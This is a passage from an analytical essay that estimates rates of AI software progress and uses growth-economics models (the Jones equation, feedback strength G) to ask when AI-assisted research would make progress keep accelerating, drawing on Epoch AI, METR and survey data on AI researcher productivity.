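Estimates of software progress disagree far more. One method, also used in the GPT-2 example, tracks how much compute successive models needed to reach a fixed level of capability.

Comparing pairs of models is easy to follow, but few models have both a known amount of compute and nearly equal capability, so a single pair can distort the result. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. If that difference were due to a month of progress, efficiency would be growing by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, per year. Ho and colleagues use the example as a warning. A more likely explanation is that OpenAI was already more efficient than xAI.

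The alternative is to fit a single equation relating capability, compute and release date to many models at once. This uses more of the data, but the estimate can't be trusted if the equation is wrong. A 2024 paper on language models, led by Anson Ho, used this method to estimate growth of 3x a year for pretraining. It assumed, falsely, that software improves exponentially and is equally good at every laboratory on any given date. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that this could make the estimate much too high or much too low, and that true growth may be nine times slower. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho calls this criticism potentially devastating.

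Whitfill's own 2025 estimate, made with two co-authors, is also low. Cunningham and colleagues report it as 3.5x a year for the whole training process. Epoch AI lists it as 3x and describes it as mostly covering pretraining, because developers publish little about compute in the later stages. Aaron Scher's 2025 analysis, which tracked falling compute requirements, produced a much higher estimate.

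| Estimate | Software progress a year | Range | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and others, 2024 | 3x | 1.5x–64x | One equation, pretraining only |
| Whitfill and others, 2025 | 3x or 3.5x | 2x–40x | One equation |
| Scher, 2025 | 16x | 2x–200x | Falling compute at fixed capability |
| Ho and colleagues, December 2025, main result | 6x | 2x–50x | Slope within model families |
| Same paper, simple regression | 20x | 7x–40x | One equation |
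| Same paper, direct observation | 10x | 2x–400x | Falling compute at fixed capability |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | 10x | 2x–50x | Judgement, all training stages |

The ranges don't all mean the same thing. Most are 95% intervals, but Scher's is an 80% interval around his overall guess of 20x, and the last range is an 80% interval for one researcher's best guess. The 2x to 400x range is the spread of individual comparisons, a method Ho and colleagues consider quite unreliable.

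Part of the disagreement is about what counts as software. The 2024 figure leaves out post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to follow instructions or to reason. It therefore misses the roughly tenfold efficiency gain that, according to Epoch AI, early reasoning models brought on science and mathematics benchmarks. Progress may also have sped up since the period the older study covers. Some methods help more at large scale, so the estimate also depends on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* puts a decade of progress at possibly only twentyfold for runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, compared with 22,000-fold in the older estimate.

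The estimate of software progress also depends on the assumed slope of the capability relation. Ho and colleagues measured how much capability improved at a fixed amount of compute, and found a median gain of about 0.4 a year in the original units of their index. This gain can be converted into compute saved by dividing it by the slope, which is the capability gained when compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). With the average slope from their model families, 0.168, the result is 2.4 factors of e, or about 11x a year. With the steeper slope of 6.5 ECI points, or roughly 0.27 in the original units, the result is about 4x a year. Two researchers who agree on how much models have improved can therefore differ by more than a factor of two on software progress.

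Comparing individual models can serve as a check. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. From this comparison, Epoch AI estimates that algorithmic efficiency grew 2x to 5x a year, close to the 2x to 6x in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Neither range fully captures the recent gains from post-training. A reasonable estimate for pretraining historically is 3x a year. The rate for the whole training process is probably higher, with 10x a year as a rough guess.

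### A worked example

If training compute grows 4.5x a year and software improves 3x a year, effective compute grows 4.5 × 3 = 13.5x a year, or 1.50 + 1.10 = 2.60 in natural logarithms. This is roughly in line with the recent rate of about 10x estimated by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.

At 6.5 ECI points for each factor of e, the forecast is 2.60 × 6.5, or about 17 points a year. Hardware growth alone would give 1.50 × 6.5, or about 10 points a year. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has gained 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared. Epoch had earlier put the rate at about 15.

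The forecast of 17 is fairly close to the measured 14 or 15 for such rough inputs, but the match is weak evidence for any one input. The slope of 6.5 probably already includes some gains from better software, so adding software growth counts those gains twice and raises the forecast. The slope within Ho and colleagues' model families was only about 4 ECI points, and the table shows both slopes. Training compute grows 4.5x a year in every row.

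| Software progress a year | Effective compute a year | ECI points a year at slope 6.5 | ECI points a year at slope 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4.5x | 9.8 | 6.0 |
| 3x | 13.5x | 16.9 | 10.4 |
| 9x | 40.5x | 24.1 | 14.8 |
| 10x | 45x | 24.7 | 15.2 |
| 40x | 180x | 33.8 | 20.8 |
| 100x | 450x | 39.7 | 24.4 |

If software progress is 10x a year, the steep slope of 6.5 predicts about 25 points, far more than Epoch AI has measured. The shallow slope of 4 predicts 15, which fits very well. The ECI scores are also compatible with software progress of 3x a year and the steep slope, but they count against 3x with the shallow slope. Anyone who raises the estimate of software progress in this forecast therefore has to consider lowering the slope too.

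### What a faster pace of software progress adds

Suppose AI assistance doubles the pace of software progress, so that developers make two years of gains in one. The yearly software factor rises from 3x to 3 × 3 = 9x, and effective compute grows 40.5x a year instead of 13.5x. The growth rate is the natural logarithm of the effective compute factor, so it rises from 2.60 to 3.70, by a factor of about 1.4, not 3. The number of ECI points gained per year rises by the same proportion.

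The increase is smaller than a doubling because the AI assistance in this example does nothing for hardware. If software accounts for a share s of the total growth rate and its pace rises by a factor m, the total rate rises by a factor of

1 + s(m − 1)

If software improves 3x a year, its share of the total logarithmic growth rate, s, is 1.10/2.60, or 42%. To double the total rate while compute growth stays the same, software's logarithmic rate has to be multiplied by a factor, m, of about 3.4, which means software progress of about 40x a year.

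If software progress is already 10x a year, it accounts for 60% of the total growth rate. Doubling its pace takes it to 100x a year and raises the total rate by a factor of 1.6. Doubling the total rate requires software progress to be 2.7 times as fast, or 450x a year. That yearly factor is much larger than 40x, but the proportional speed-up is smaller. Uncertainty about past software progress therefore affects both the forecast without AI assistance and the estimate of how much difference that assistance can make.

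These calculations assume that compute grows independently of AI. In Davidson's simulation, AI also speeds up chip research and raises economic output, which pays for larger training runs. These effects would make T grow faster, though new chips and data centres take longer to produce than new code.

Growth can be fast even if AI self-improvement changes only its slope. Without any acceleration, effective compute would grow by Davidson's factor of 10,000 in about three and a half years at 13.5x a year, and in two and a half at 40.5x. He expected human effort alone to take eight years, mostly because he deliberately assumed slow software progress, with a doubling time of two and a half years in the historical data. At 3x a year, software doubles in less than eight months. The 10,000 is a guess, so these durations are a better guide to the speed of growth than to when AI will be able to do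 any particular job.

### The same forecast against physical compute

On a chart of capability against effective compute, the baseline forecast looks the same with or without self-improvement. Every model lies on one line, and faster software progress only means that new models reach a given point on it sooner. The effect of self-improvement becomes visible when the horizontal axis shows physical training compute, which is also easier to estimate.

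At 4.5x a year, training compute takes about a year and a half to grow tenfold. Over that time models gain 15 ECI points from the extra compute (at a slope of 6.5) and 11 from better software, so the line rises 26 points for each tenfold increase. If software progress doubles its pace, the compute still brings 15 points but the software brings 22, and the line rises 37 points. For each factor of e in physical compute, the gain is

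6.5 × (1 + ln(growth of A) / ln(growth of T))

As long as both growth rates are constant, so is this gain, and the line is straight.

In the next table, AI assistance starts to matter after year 2. If only the slope changes, software progress rises from 3x to 9x a year and stays there. If the shape changes, it keeps rising after 9x, to 27x and then 81x.

| Year | Training compute (year 0 = 1) | ECI gain: old trend | ECI gain: slope change | ECI gain: shape change |
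|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| 2 | 20 | 34 | 34 | 34 |
| 3 | 91 | 51 | 58 | 58 |
| 4 | 410 | 68 | 82 | 89 |
| 5 | 1,845 | 85 | 106 | 127 |

With training compute plotted on a logarithmic axis, the slope-change column forms a line that bends once and is otherwise straight, while the shape-change column keeps curving upwards. The two columns are identical in year 3 and only 7 points apart in year 4, which is about half a year of progress at the current rate.

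This kind of chart can also mislead, because the line steepens whenever physical compute grows more slowly relative to software. If compute growth drops from 4.5x to 2x a year while software progress stays at 3x, models gain less than 12 points a year instead of 17. But the line against physical compute rises 39 points per tenfold instead of 26, because compute takes longer to grow tenfold and more software progress accumulates in that time. A steeper line therefore indicates faster software progress only if compute growth hasn't slowed.

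## When feedback from AI steepens growth and when it makes growth keep accelerating

The baseline forecast simply assumes that growth speeds up, either once or continually. Which would happen depends on how much better AI adds to research, compared with how quickly discoveries get harder to make. A standard equation from growth economics makes that comparison exact.

### The Jones equation

The economist Charles Jones introduced the equation in 1995, in a theory of growth in which ideas become harder to find. For AI, with a suitable choice of units, it reads

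new efficiency per year = R^λ × A^(1 − β)

A is algorithmic efficiency. R is research effort, the combined input from human researchers, AI researchers and compute for experiments.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much progress increases with more simultaneous effort. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the efficiency gained in a year. It is usually lower because researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's results and spend time coordinating, which Ord calls the stepping-on-toes effect. At λ = 0.5, doubling the effort increases the yearly gain by only 41%.

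The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Its role is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β)

If β is 1, every doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate from a given research effort. If β is 0, ideas never get harder to find, and constant effort produces steady exponential growth. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives examples of easy gains that AI research has already used up, such as removing duplicate text from web training data.

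For the growth rate to stay constant, R^λ has to rise exactly as fast as A^β. Growth rates multiply by the exponents, so λ × (growth of R) = β × (growth of A), and therefore

r = λ/β = (growth of A) / (growth of R)

The ratio r is the returns to research. At r = 1, efficiency triples every year if research effort also triples every year. At r = 0.5, tripling efficiency every year takes a ninefold increase in effort every year. Cunningham and colleagues point out that r can therefore be measured from the growth rates of efficiency and research effort, without separate values for λ and β. But this method is exact only while efficiency grows at a steady rate, so it becomes less reliable once AI starts to change that rate.

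### A single gain in productivity

Suppose λ and β are both 1, and research effort and efficiency each triple every year. Then a new coding tool permanently doubles every researcher's output. Efficiency grows 5x in the first year after that, 3.4x in the second and 3.1x in the third, and its annual growth keeps falling back toward 3x.

As Davidson noted of one-off jumps, the growth rate falls back, but the gain in level lasts. Efficiency ends up twice as high as it would otherwise have been, or 2^r times as high in the general case. A tool that makes researchers ten times as productive causes a bigger jump and a larger permanent gain in level, but the slope still returns to its old value.

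### Feedback strength

AI assistance differs from a single new tool because it improves as algorithms improve. The simplest way to write this is

R = H × A^φ

H stands for the outside inputs, such as human researchers and the chips used to run both experiments and AI researchers. The exponent φ (phi) is the percentage by which research effort rises, through better AI, when algorithmic efficiency rises by one per cent. If AI doesn't help with research, φ is 0.

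Feedback strength, G, is the product of the two quantities:

G = r × φ

If r = 1 and φ = 0.5, then G is 0.5. Without feedback, a 1 per cent increase in outside inputs would raise efficiency by 1 per cent in the long run. With feedback, the better AI also adds 0.5 per cent to research effort, which raises efficiency by another 0.5 per cent. The next round adds 0.25 per cent, and so on, for a total of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 per cent. For any G below 1, the series adds up to 1/(1 − G). If G is 1 or more, the rounds don't shrink and the series has no finite sum.

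Putting H × A^φ in place of R in the growth equation gives

growth rate of A = H^λ × A^(β(G − 1))

With H fixed, one per cent more efficiency therefore changes the growth rate by β(G − 1) per cent. The sign depends only on whether G is above or below 1, and β determines how quickly the change happens. The scale of the research effort doesn't affect G in this equation, so a laboratory with ten times as many researchers makes faster progress but is no closer to the threshold of G = 1.

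| AI's contribution to research | Outside inputs | Growth rate of algorithmic efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| A single productivity gain | growing | jumps, then falls back to the old rate |
| Continuing feedback, G between 0 and 1 | growing | settles at 1/(1 − G) times the old rate |
| Continuing feedback, G between 0 and 1 | fixed | fades |
| Continuing feedback, G above 1 | fixed | keeps rising |

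### What a permanently steeper slope requires

With G below 1, growth in the outside inputs keeps pushing the growth rate of efficiency up, while the increasing difficulty of research pulls it down. The two balance at

growth of A = r × (growth of H) / (1 − G)

Without feedback, efficiency would grow at r × (growth of H), so 1/(1 − G) is the slope multiplier. It multiplies the growth rate, which is the logarithm of the yearly growth factor. If efficiency would grow 3x a year without help from AI, a feedback strength of G = 0.5 doubles the logarithm and gives 9x, which is the slope change in the baseline example. At G = 0.8 the multiplier is 5 and efficiency grows 3⁵ = 243x a year. At G = 0.9 it grows about 59,000x a year. Feedback that changes only the slope can therefore make progress far faster than any on record.

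The steeper slope lasts only as long as the outside inputs keep growing. If a company stops hiring and buying chips while G is 0.5, AI still helps, but each round of improvement produces a next round only half as large, and growth slows. The forecast that self-improvement changes only the slope therefore holds only if feedback stays below the threshold and people keep adding researchers and compute from outside.

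G also has to stay roughly constant. If it rises from 0.5 to 0.8 as AI takes on more kinds of research, the multiplier rises from 2 to 5, and growth speeds up for as long as G keeps rising. This changes the shape of growth even though G never reaches 1, but the acceleration isn't self-sustaining. If bottlenecks weaken the feedback, the multiplier falls instead.

Even with a constant G, the new slope takes time to appear. Suppose feedback of 0.5 suddenly switches on, with λ = β = 1 and outside inputs tripling every year. The yearly growth of efficiency rises from 3x to 4x, then 6.3x, 7.8x and 8.6x as it approaches 9x. For the first few years, this looks like the start of continuing acceleration. The approach takes longer nearer the threshold. At G = 0.9, the growth rate takes two years to get halfway to its final value, and by then efficiency is growing by a factor of several hundred a year.

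If G is exactly 1, fixed outside inputs give steady exponential growth. If the inputs grow instead, the growth rate itself rises exponentially, which produces the doubly exponential growth that Ord discusses.

### Doubling times above and below the threshold

When outside inputs stay fixed, the growth equation implies that each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β(1 − G)) times as long as the one before. With β = 1 and G = 0.8, this constant factor is 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last. With β = 1 and G = 1.2, it is 2^(−0.2), or about 0.87, so each doubling takes about 13% less time.

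In the table the first doubling takes eight months, which is close to what growth of 3x a year implies.

| Doubling | G = 0.8 | G = 1 | G = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 8 months | 8 months | 8 months |
| 2nd | 9.2 months | 8 months | 7.0 months |
| 5th | 13.9 months | 8 months | 4.6 months |
| 10th | 27.9 months | 8 months | 2.3 months |
| Time for the first 10 | 13.5 years | 6.7 years | 3.9 years |
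| Time for the first 20 | 67 years | 13.3 years | 4.8 years |

After two doublings, the columns are still similar. The tenth doubling takes twelve times as long at G = 0.8 as at G = 1.2. With a smaller β, the difference would take longer to appear. At β = 0.5 and G = 1.2, each doubling would take about 93% as long as the one before.

At G = 0.8 growth never stops, but it eventually follows the fifth power of time instead of an exponential. At G = 1.2 it approaches a vertical asymptote, because all the doublings together would take about 5.2 years. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) uses the term "software intelligence explosion" for an acceleration like this, in which better software drives progress while computing power stays fixed.

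Some limit would stop the process before the date when the equation makes efficiency infinite. Efficiency could approach a ceiling, which would lower the returns to research and bring G back below 1. Ord stresses another limit, the generation time, which is how long an improvement takes to go once round the loop. People or AI systems have to design, train and test each new model before it can help with the next. If generation time has a minimum, only finitely many rounds fit into any finite period, so efficiency can't become infinite on any date, however large each improvement is.

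Suppose every round improves efficiency threefold, and automation shortens a round from a year to a month, which is the shortest a round can be. Growth accelerates from 3x a year to 3¹², or about 530,000x, a year, then stays at that rate until efficiency approaches a ceiling. Ord considers a path like this plausible, with exponential growth at human speed, a period of acceleration, exponential growth at machine speed and finally a plateau. On a logarithmic axis, the acceleration would be a bend between two straight lines.

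*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* derives a similar limit from a different model. Its "reproduction number" measures the feedback from AI against the increasing difficulty of research and, like G, has a threshold of 1. With a reproduction number of 1.2 and a development cycle of six months, a small gain in capability can grow by at most about 20% per cycle, or 44% a year. More researchers or chips bring the rate closer to this limit, but only a shorter cycle or stronger feedback can raise the limit itself.

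### How training compute feeds through

The equations so far let AI researchers improve only when algorithms do. But capability depends on effective compute, A × T, so a model trained with more compute is also a better researcher. If nothing else differs, one per cent more training compute adds as much to research effort as one per cent more efficiency:

R = H × (A × T)^φ

Training compute then acts as another outside input to research. In steady growth,

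growth of A = (r × growth of H + G × growth of T) / (1 − G)

Adding the growth of T itself gives a simpler result for effective compute:

growth of A × T = (r × growth of H + growth of T) / (1 − G)

The multiplier therefore applies to the whole growth rate of effective compute, including hardware. In the baseline example, the logarithmic growth rates are 1.10 for software and 1.50 for training compute, which add up to 2.60. With G = 0.5, the total doubles to 5.20. Software then improves by about 40x a year, compared with 9x in the calculation without this channel. At 6.5 ECI points for each factor of e in effective compute, models gain 34 points a year instead of 17.

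If training compute then stopped growing while H kept growing, software progress would gradually slow from 40x back to 9x a year, and the yearly gain would fall from 34 points to 14. Half of the lost 20 points come directly from the missing compute growth, and the other half from slower algorithmic research, because the AI researchers no longer improve as quickly. A slope-only forecast therefore depends more on compute than you would expect from adding up the growth rates.

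The channel may be weaker than these numbers imply. Better algorithms can make a model more capable and cheaper to run, so a laboratory can afford more copies of it. More training compute often means a larger model, which costs more to run, so one per cent more T might add less to research than one per cent more A. The example also treats 3x a year as the rate without feedback, although training compute and early AI tools may already have contributed to it.

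### Combining several loops

Research progress can lead to further progress by more than one path. Cunningham and colleagues draw these paths as loops of arrows between quantities and give each arrow an elasticity. They multiply the elasticities along each loop to get its strength, then add the loops' strengths to get the total feedback on new efficiency. Efficiency growth accelerates without outside help if the total is above 1.

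Existing efficiency affects new discoveries directly, with an elasticity of 1 − β. It also affects them through capability and research effort. Take λ = β = 0.5, and suppose that one per cent more efficiency raises capability by 6.5%, measured as e^ECI, and that each per cent of capability adds 0.1% to research effort. (The 0.1 is invented for the example.)

- Direct loop: 1 − 0.5 = 0.5
- Loop through AI capability: 6.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.325
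- Total: 0.825

The total is below 1, so progress would fade with fixed inputs. Calculating G gives the same result, since r is 1 and φ is 6.5 × 0.1, which makes G 0.65. In general, the condition is (1 − β) + λφ > 1, which rearranges to λφ/β > 1, or G > 1.

The choice of capability scale doesn't affect the result, as long as both elasticities use the same scale. If Epoch AI's units gave a slope of 13 instead of 6.5, each 1% increase in capability would add only 0.05% to research effort, and the product would still be 0.65.

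Simple addition is enough when only efficiency builds up over time. But better AI also earns money, which pays for chips and data, so training compute becomes part of another feedback loop rather than an outside input. When several quantities build up together, the test uses a matrix of how strongly each one speeds up the growth of the others. The system accelerates if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the quantities amplify one another as a group, is above 1.

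In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, this is again a sum, now of three terms: G, a term for money spent on training compute and data, and a term for money spent on experiments and on running AI researchers. If G is 0.7 and the two economic terms add up to 0.4, the total is 1.1, and growth keeps accelerating even though the software loop alone would fade. The acceleration would probably be slower than one driven by software, because data centres take a long time to build.

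Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, derive the general condition for explosive growth in a network of research sectors that improve one another. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and just 5% of research in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. The result shows how much modest feedback from other sectors can add in such a model. It is weaker evidence about the date, because the equations must have stopped describing the world by the time they reach a singularity.

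Improvements also pass between laboratories through publication, hiring or shared tools. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* extends its model to several laboratories and finds they can pass the threshold together even if each is below it alone. For example, if two similar laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own work, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's advances, the number for the pair is 1.1. A laboratory that measured only its own loop would underestimate the feedback across the industry.

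### Why full automation doesn't guarantee an explosion

Good's premise concerns who does the research, but his conclusion also needs a claim about G.

Suppose AI systems do all the research and match the quality of human work, while the number of chips stays fixed. If efficiency gains make the systems cheaper to run in the same proportion, one per cent more efficiency means one per cent more AI researchers, so φ is 1 and G equals r. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe the outcomes after full automation in the same way. Progress fades if r is below 1, continues at the same rate if r equals 1, and accelerates if r is above 1. (Ord uses the letter r for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β, but in this example it is also above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β.)

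In their review of the effects of full automation, Trammell and Korinek conclude that machines that automated production, and so could make more machines, would dramatically raise economic growth. Automating research would speed up this change but might not cause it by itself.

Growth that fades can still be extremely fast at first. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems reach expert level at today's running costs, one leading developer's existing compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, whereas leading companies employ thousands. If research effort jumped a thousandfold on the day of full automation, with β = 1, λ = 0.7, and no shortage of chips for experiments, the growth rate would jump by a factor of 1,000^0.7, or about 126. Growth would start to slow immediately because G is only 0.7. But if efficiency had been growing 3x a year beforehand,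 the growth rate would stay above its old level until efficiency had risen ten-million-fold. That would take about three years, compared with nearly fifteen at the old rate. A real transition would be more gradual and might reach a ceiling sooner, so the three years is only an illustration, but a loop below the threshold could still transform AI.

G could also be above 1 when r is below 1. Assuming that φ equals 1 means counting only cheaper copies of the same researcher. Ord calls the resulting growth a labour explosion and regards it as a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent. If r is 0.8 and such improvements raise φ to 1.5, G is 1.2.

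Acceleration doesn't require full automation either. In Tadepalli's model, the share of research tasks that only humans can do keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, and progress can still accelerate with fixed compute and staff. The model splits φ into an efficiency channel (how much research AI gets from each unit of compute on tasks it can already do) and a capability channel (the share of tasks it can do at all).

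Measuring research effort as a single total hides the difference between improving AI's efficiency and improving its capability. By that measure, Tadepalli notes, enough first-year computer science students would outperform Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. When research requires many different tasks, more output on some can't fully replace output on the others. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to humans limit progress. If only capability improves, a fixed stock of compute has to cover more and more tasks, and research effort stops growing.

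In the long run, the slower channel determines φ. Suppose r is 1, and one per cent more algorithmic efficiency raises AI's research output per unit of compute by 1.2%. That channel alone would make growth accelerate. But suppose the same one per cent raises the limit imposed by human-only tasks by only 0.8%. Then G is 0.8, and growth with fixed inputs eventually fades. Growth would keep accelerating only if AI also learned to do the remaining human tasks faster, so that the limit rose by more than one per cent for each one per cent gain in efficiency.

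## Estimating how strong the feedback is

Self-improvement sustains its own acceleration only if G is above 1. G is the product of r, the returns to research, and φ, the percentage by which research effort rises when a one per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency makes AI better. Decades of software history provide evidence about r, but there is much less evidence about φ because AI has done a noticeable share of AI research only since about 2025. Researchers therefore infer φ from surveys, budgets, or an assumption about what full automation would bring.

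### Returns to research in past software

Researchers estimate r for a field by comparing the growth of its software efficiency with the growth of the effort behind it. In 2024, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho surveyed methods for doing this. Cunningham and colleagues cite that survey and the work of Eth and Davidson for the finding that software progress doesn't accelerate through its own effect on later discoveries. Steady progress therefore needs growing effort, and it is still an open question whether AI could supply it.

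Eth and Davidson think AI improving its own software could probably make progress accelerate. They used data on software progress from several areas of machine learning and computer science, and measured effort by the number of human researchers in each field. Software efficiency had probably grown faster than the number of researchers, which puts r above 1. They treat the fixed supply of chips and the months needed for each training run as separate obstacles. They expect workarounds because more efficient algorithms have let both experiments and training runs use less computing power in the past.

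A count of researchers leaves out the computing power they used. If computing power grew faster than headcount, some of the progress from computing is counted as a return to researchers, and the estimate of r is too high.

Ho and the economist Parker Whitfill made newer estimates in 2025, using publications in each field as a stand-in for research effort. According to Chan and colleagues, the central estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models are between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% range for language models, 1.1 to 3.2, is entirely above 1, but the other two ranges, 0.7 to 2.1 and 0.4 to 2.7, extend below 1.

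Ho and Whitfill don't put much trust in these numbers. Counting publications in one field leaves out the work it borrows from others. Language models, for example, rely on residual connections, shortcuts between a network's layers that owe a lot to computer vision research. If the uncounted fields grew more slowly than the counted ones, total effort did too, and the true r is higher; if they grew faster, it is lower. The only figure for output is an average rate of software progress, so the estimates are calculated as if that rate was constant.

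Chan and colleagues give further reasons why estimates of r could be too high or too low. The data come from years in which training compute grew rapidly, and some software gains may have depended on that growth, so r could be lower once compute stops growing. Most estimates also leave out gains from post-training and better tools for using a model, and including them would raise r. The Jones equation is also being applied far outside the range in which economists tested it, which was growth of a few per cent a year.

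### Counting compute as part of research effort

Ho and Whitfill also tried a measure that includes compute. They estimated that OpenAI's compute spending grew about 3.7x a year in the years after ChatGPT's launch, while its staff grew about 2.3x a year. They assumed software progress of 3x a year.

Combining staff and compute into one measure of effort requires weights, and Ho and Whitfill took these from the budget. If a company spends its money well, the last dollar on chips brings as much progress as the last dollar on salaries, because otherwise it would move money from one to the other. Under that condition, an input's share of spending equals the percentage by which research effort rises when the input grows by one per cent. They guessed that compute took 59% to 75% of research spending and used 67%. In logarithms,

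growth of research effort = 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15

Software grew by 1.1 on the same scale, so r is 1.1/1.15, or about 0.96.

The weights on labour and compute matter even more after automation, because AI researchers add labour without adding chips for experiments. If labour has a weight of one third, doubling the number of researchers while compute stays fixed raises research effort by only 26% (a factor of 2^(1/3)). That cuts φ from 1 to about a third. The feedback strength implied by the publication data then falls from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6, and the estimate from OpenAI's inputs falls to about 0.3. Even the top of the range for language models falls from 3.2 to just above 1.

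The same historical data are consistent with explosive or fading growth, depending on how compute is assumed to affect research effort. The one-third weight is a guess about OpenAI's budget in a period when people did nearly all the research. Using this weight also means assuming that labour can partly replace compute, always at the same rate.

### Why one ECI point must add 15 per cent

Full automation is a hypothetical case. Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the loop is with the AI that companies have now. They split φ into the gain in research effort from one more ECI point and the number of points that models gain when efficiency grows by a factor of e:

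G = r × (research gain per ECI point) × (ECI points per factor of e)

They set r at about 1, because software efficiency and research effort both triple each year in their calculation. The figure for research effort is based on staff at the leading laboratories, which grew 2x to 3x a year, and the world's stock of AI chips, which grew about 3.3x. They use the slope of 6.5 for the last term. G is therefore 6.5 times the research gain per point, and it reaches 1 when that gain is 1/6.5, or about 15%.

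Claude Opus 4.8 scores one ECI point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic would therefore have met the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

The inputs behind r are dated, because the estimate of software progress comes from 2024. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to AI coding work had grown a hundredfold in six months. If that work had a 5% weight in research effort over that period, its growth alone would raise the growth rate of effort from 1.10 to about 1.5. If software efficiency still only tripled each year, r would be about 0.7, and the threshold would rise from 15% to 21% per point.

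Faster software progress would instead lower the threshold. At 10x a year with the same growth in effort, r is 2.1 and the threshold is about 7%. But that rate fits the measured ECI gains only with the shallower slope of 4, which gives a threshold of 12%. The choice between these two views of past progress therefore affects the threshold less than it first appears to, as long as the slope and the rate of software progress are consistent with each other.

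### How a fourfold gain becomes 9 per cent

To compare reality with the threshold, Cunningham and colleagues start in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. They set the productivity gain at that date to zero because studies at the time hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster, and one influential trial found that it slowed them down. By 2026, Anthropic staff surveyed for the Claude Mythos Preview system card, the report published with that model, estimated that Claude made them roughly four times as productive.

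Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Spreading a fourfold gain evenly over those points gives

ln(4) / 16 = 0.087

or about 9% per point. With r at 1 and a slope of 6.5, G is 0.56. The loop would have to be about 1.8 times as strong to sustain an acceleration.

The table shows how the result changes with the reported gain. Its last column gives the slope multiplier, 1/(1 − G).

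| Productivity gain over 16 points | Gain per ECI point | G | Long-run growth multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4x | 2.1% | 0.14 | 1.2 |
| 2x | 4.3% | 0.28 | 1.4 |
| 4x | 8.7% | 0.56 | 2.3 |
| 8x | 13.0% | 0.84 | 6.4 |
| 12x | 15.5% | 1.01 | keeps accelerating |
| 16x | 17.3% | 1.13 | keeps accelerating |

An error of a factor of two in the survey answer, in either direction, wouldn't move the loop across the threshold of 1. Halving the 9% leaves the loop far below the threshold. Doubling it takes the loop past the threshold, but because the percentages are logarithmic, that requires a 16-fold gain in productivity.

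The fourfold figure is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues say it is very likely an overestimate, and METR's survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of only 1.4x to 2x. Anthropic also reports that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, but G would stay below 1 even if productivity had risen eightfold.

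A bigger problem is that the survey covers only people's work, but the formula uses the gain in total research effort, including experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researcher salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If labour has a weight of one third, a fourfold gain in labour raises research effort by a factor of 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. That is 2.9% per point, which lowers G to 0.19.

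The 9% figure could also be too low for the newest models, because it is an average over 16 points and AI may have helped little at first and a lot later. If the first eight points had brought no gain and the last eight had brought all of it, the recent gain would be 17% per point and G would be 1.13. No one has published measurements fine enough to show how the gain was distributed. Cunningham and colleagues think the return is rising, pointing out that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. So they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future, though they find the loop isn't strong enough to sustain one now.

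### What research budgets imply

Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate the gain per point by treating a better model as equivalent to more copies of the old one, which avoids relying on people's reports of their own productivity. From an older Epoch AI study of the trade-off between training compute and running compute, they infer that one more ECI point is equivalent to having about 15% to 30% more AI researchers. Multiplying this percentage by the weight of AI researchers gives the research gain per point. As before, the weight is a share of research spending, here the share spent on the chips that run AI researchers.

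Nobody outside the laboratories knows what share of research spending goes to AI researchers. If it is 10%, one more ECI point raises research effort by 1.5% to 3%, and G is between 0.1 and 0.2. At the upper value of 30%, the share would have to be just over half for G to reach the threshold. At the lower value of 15%, G would fall slightly short even if the share were 100%.

The exchange rate between better models and more copies comes from two separate studies, which used different tasks and older models. If spending on AI researchers is growing a hundredfold in six months, it is also hard to believe that companies were already spending the right amount, so the budget share may lag well behind the true value of AI labour. Still, this method doesn't depend on self-reports, and it gives a much weaker feedback loop than the fourfold gain does.

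In a more direct test, Cunningham and colleagues at METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that human volunteers also compete to train quickly. Each additional 1% of speed costs about $2,500 in human labour, according to interviews with contributors. The agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Cunningham's team concludes that spending more on running AI researchers currently adds little once the easy improvements are gone. The agents' progress curve comes from a single run on one small model, so it is weak evidence of how a better model would do.

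### Naam's estimate and the replies to it

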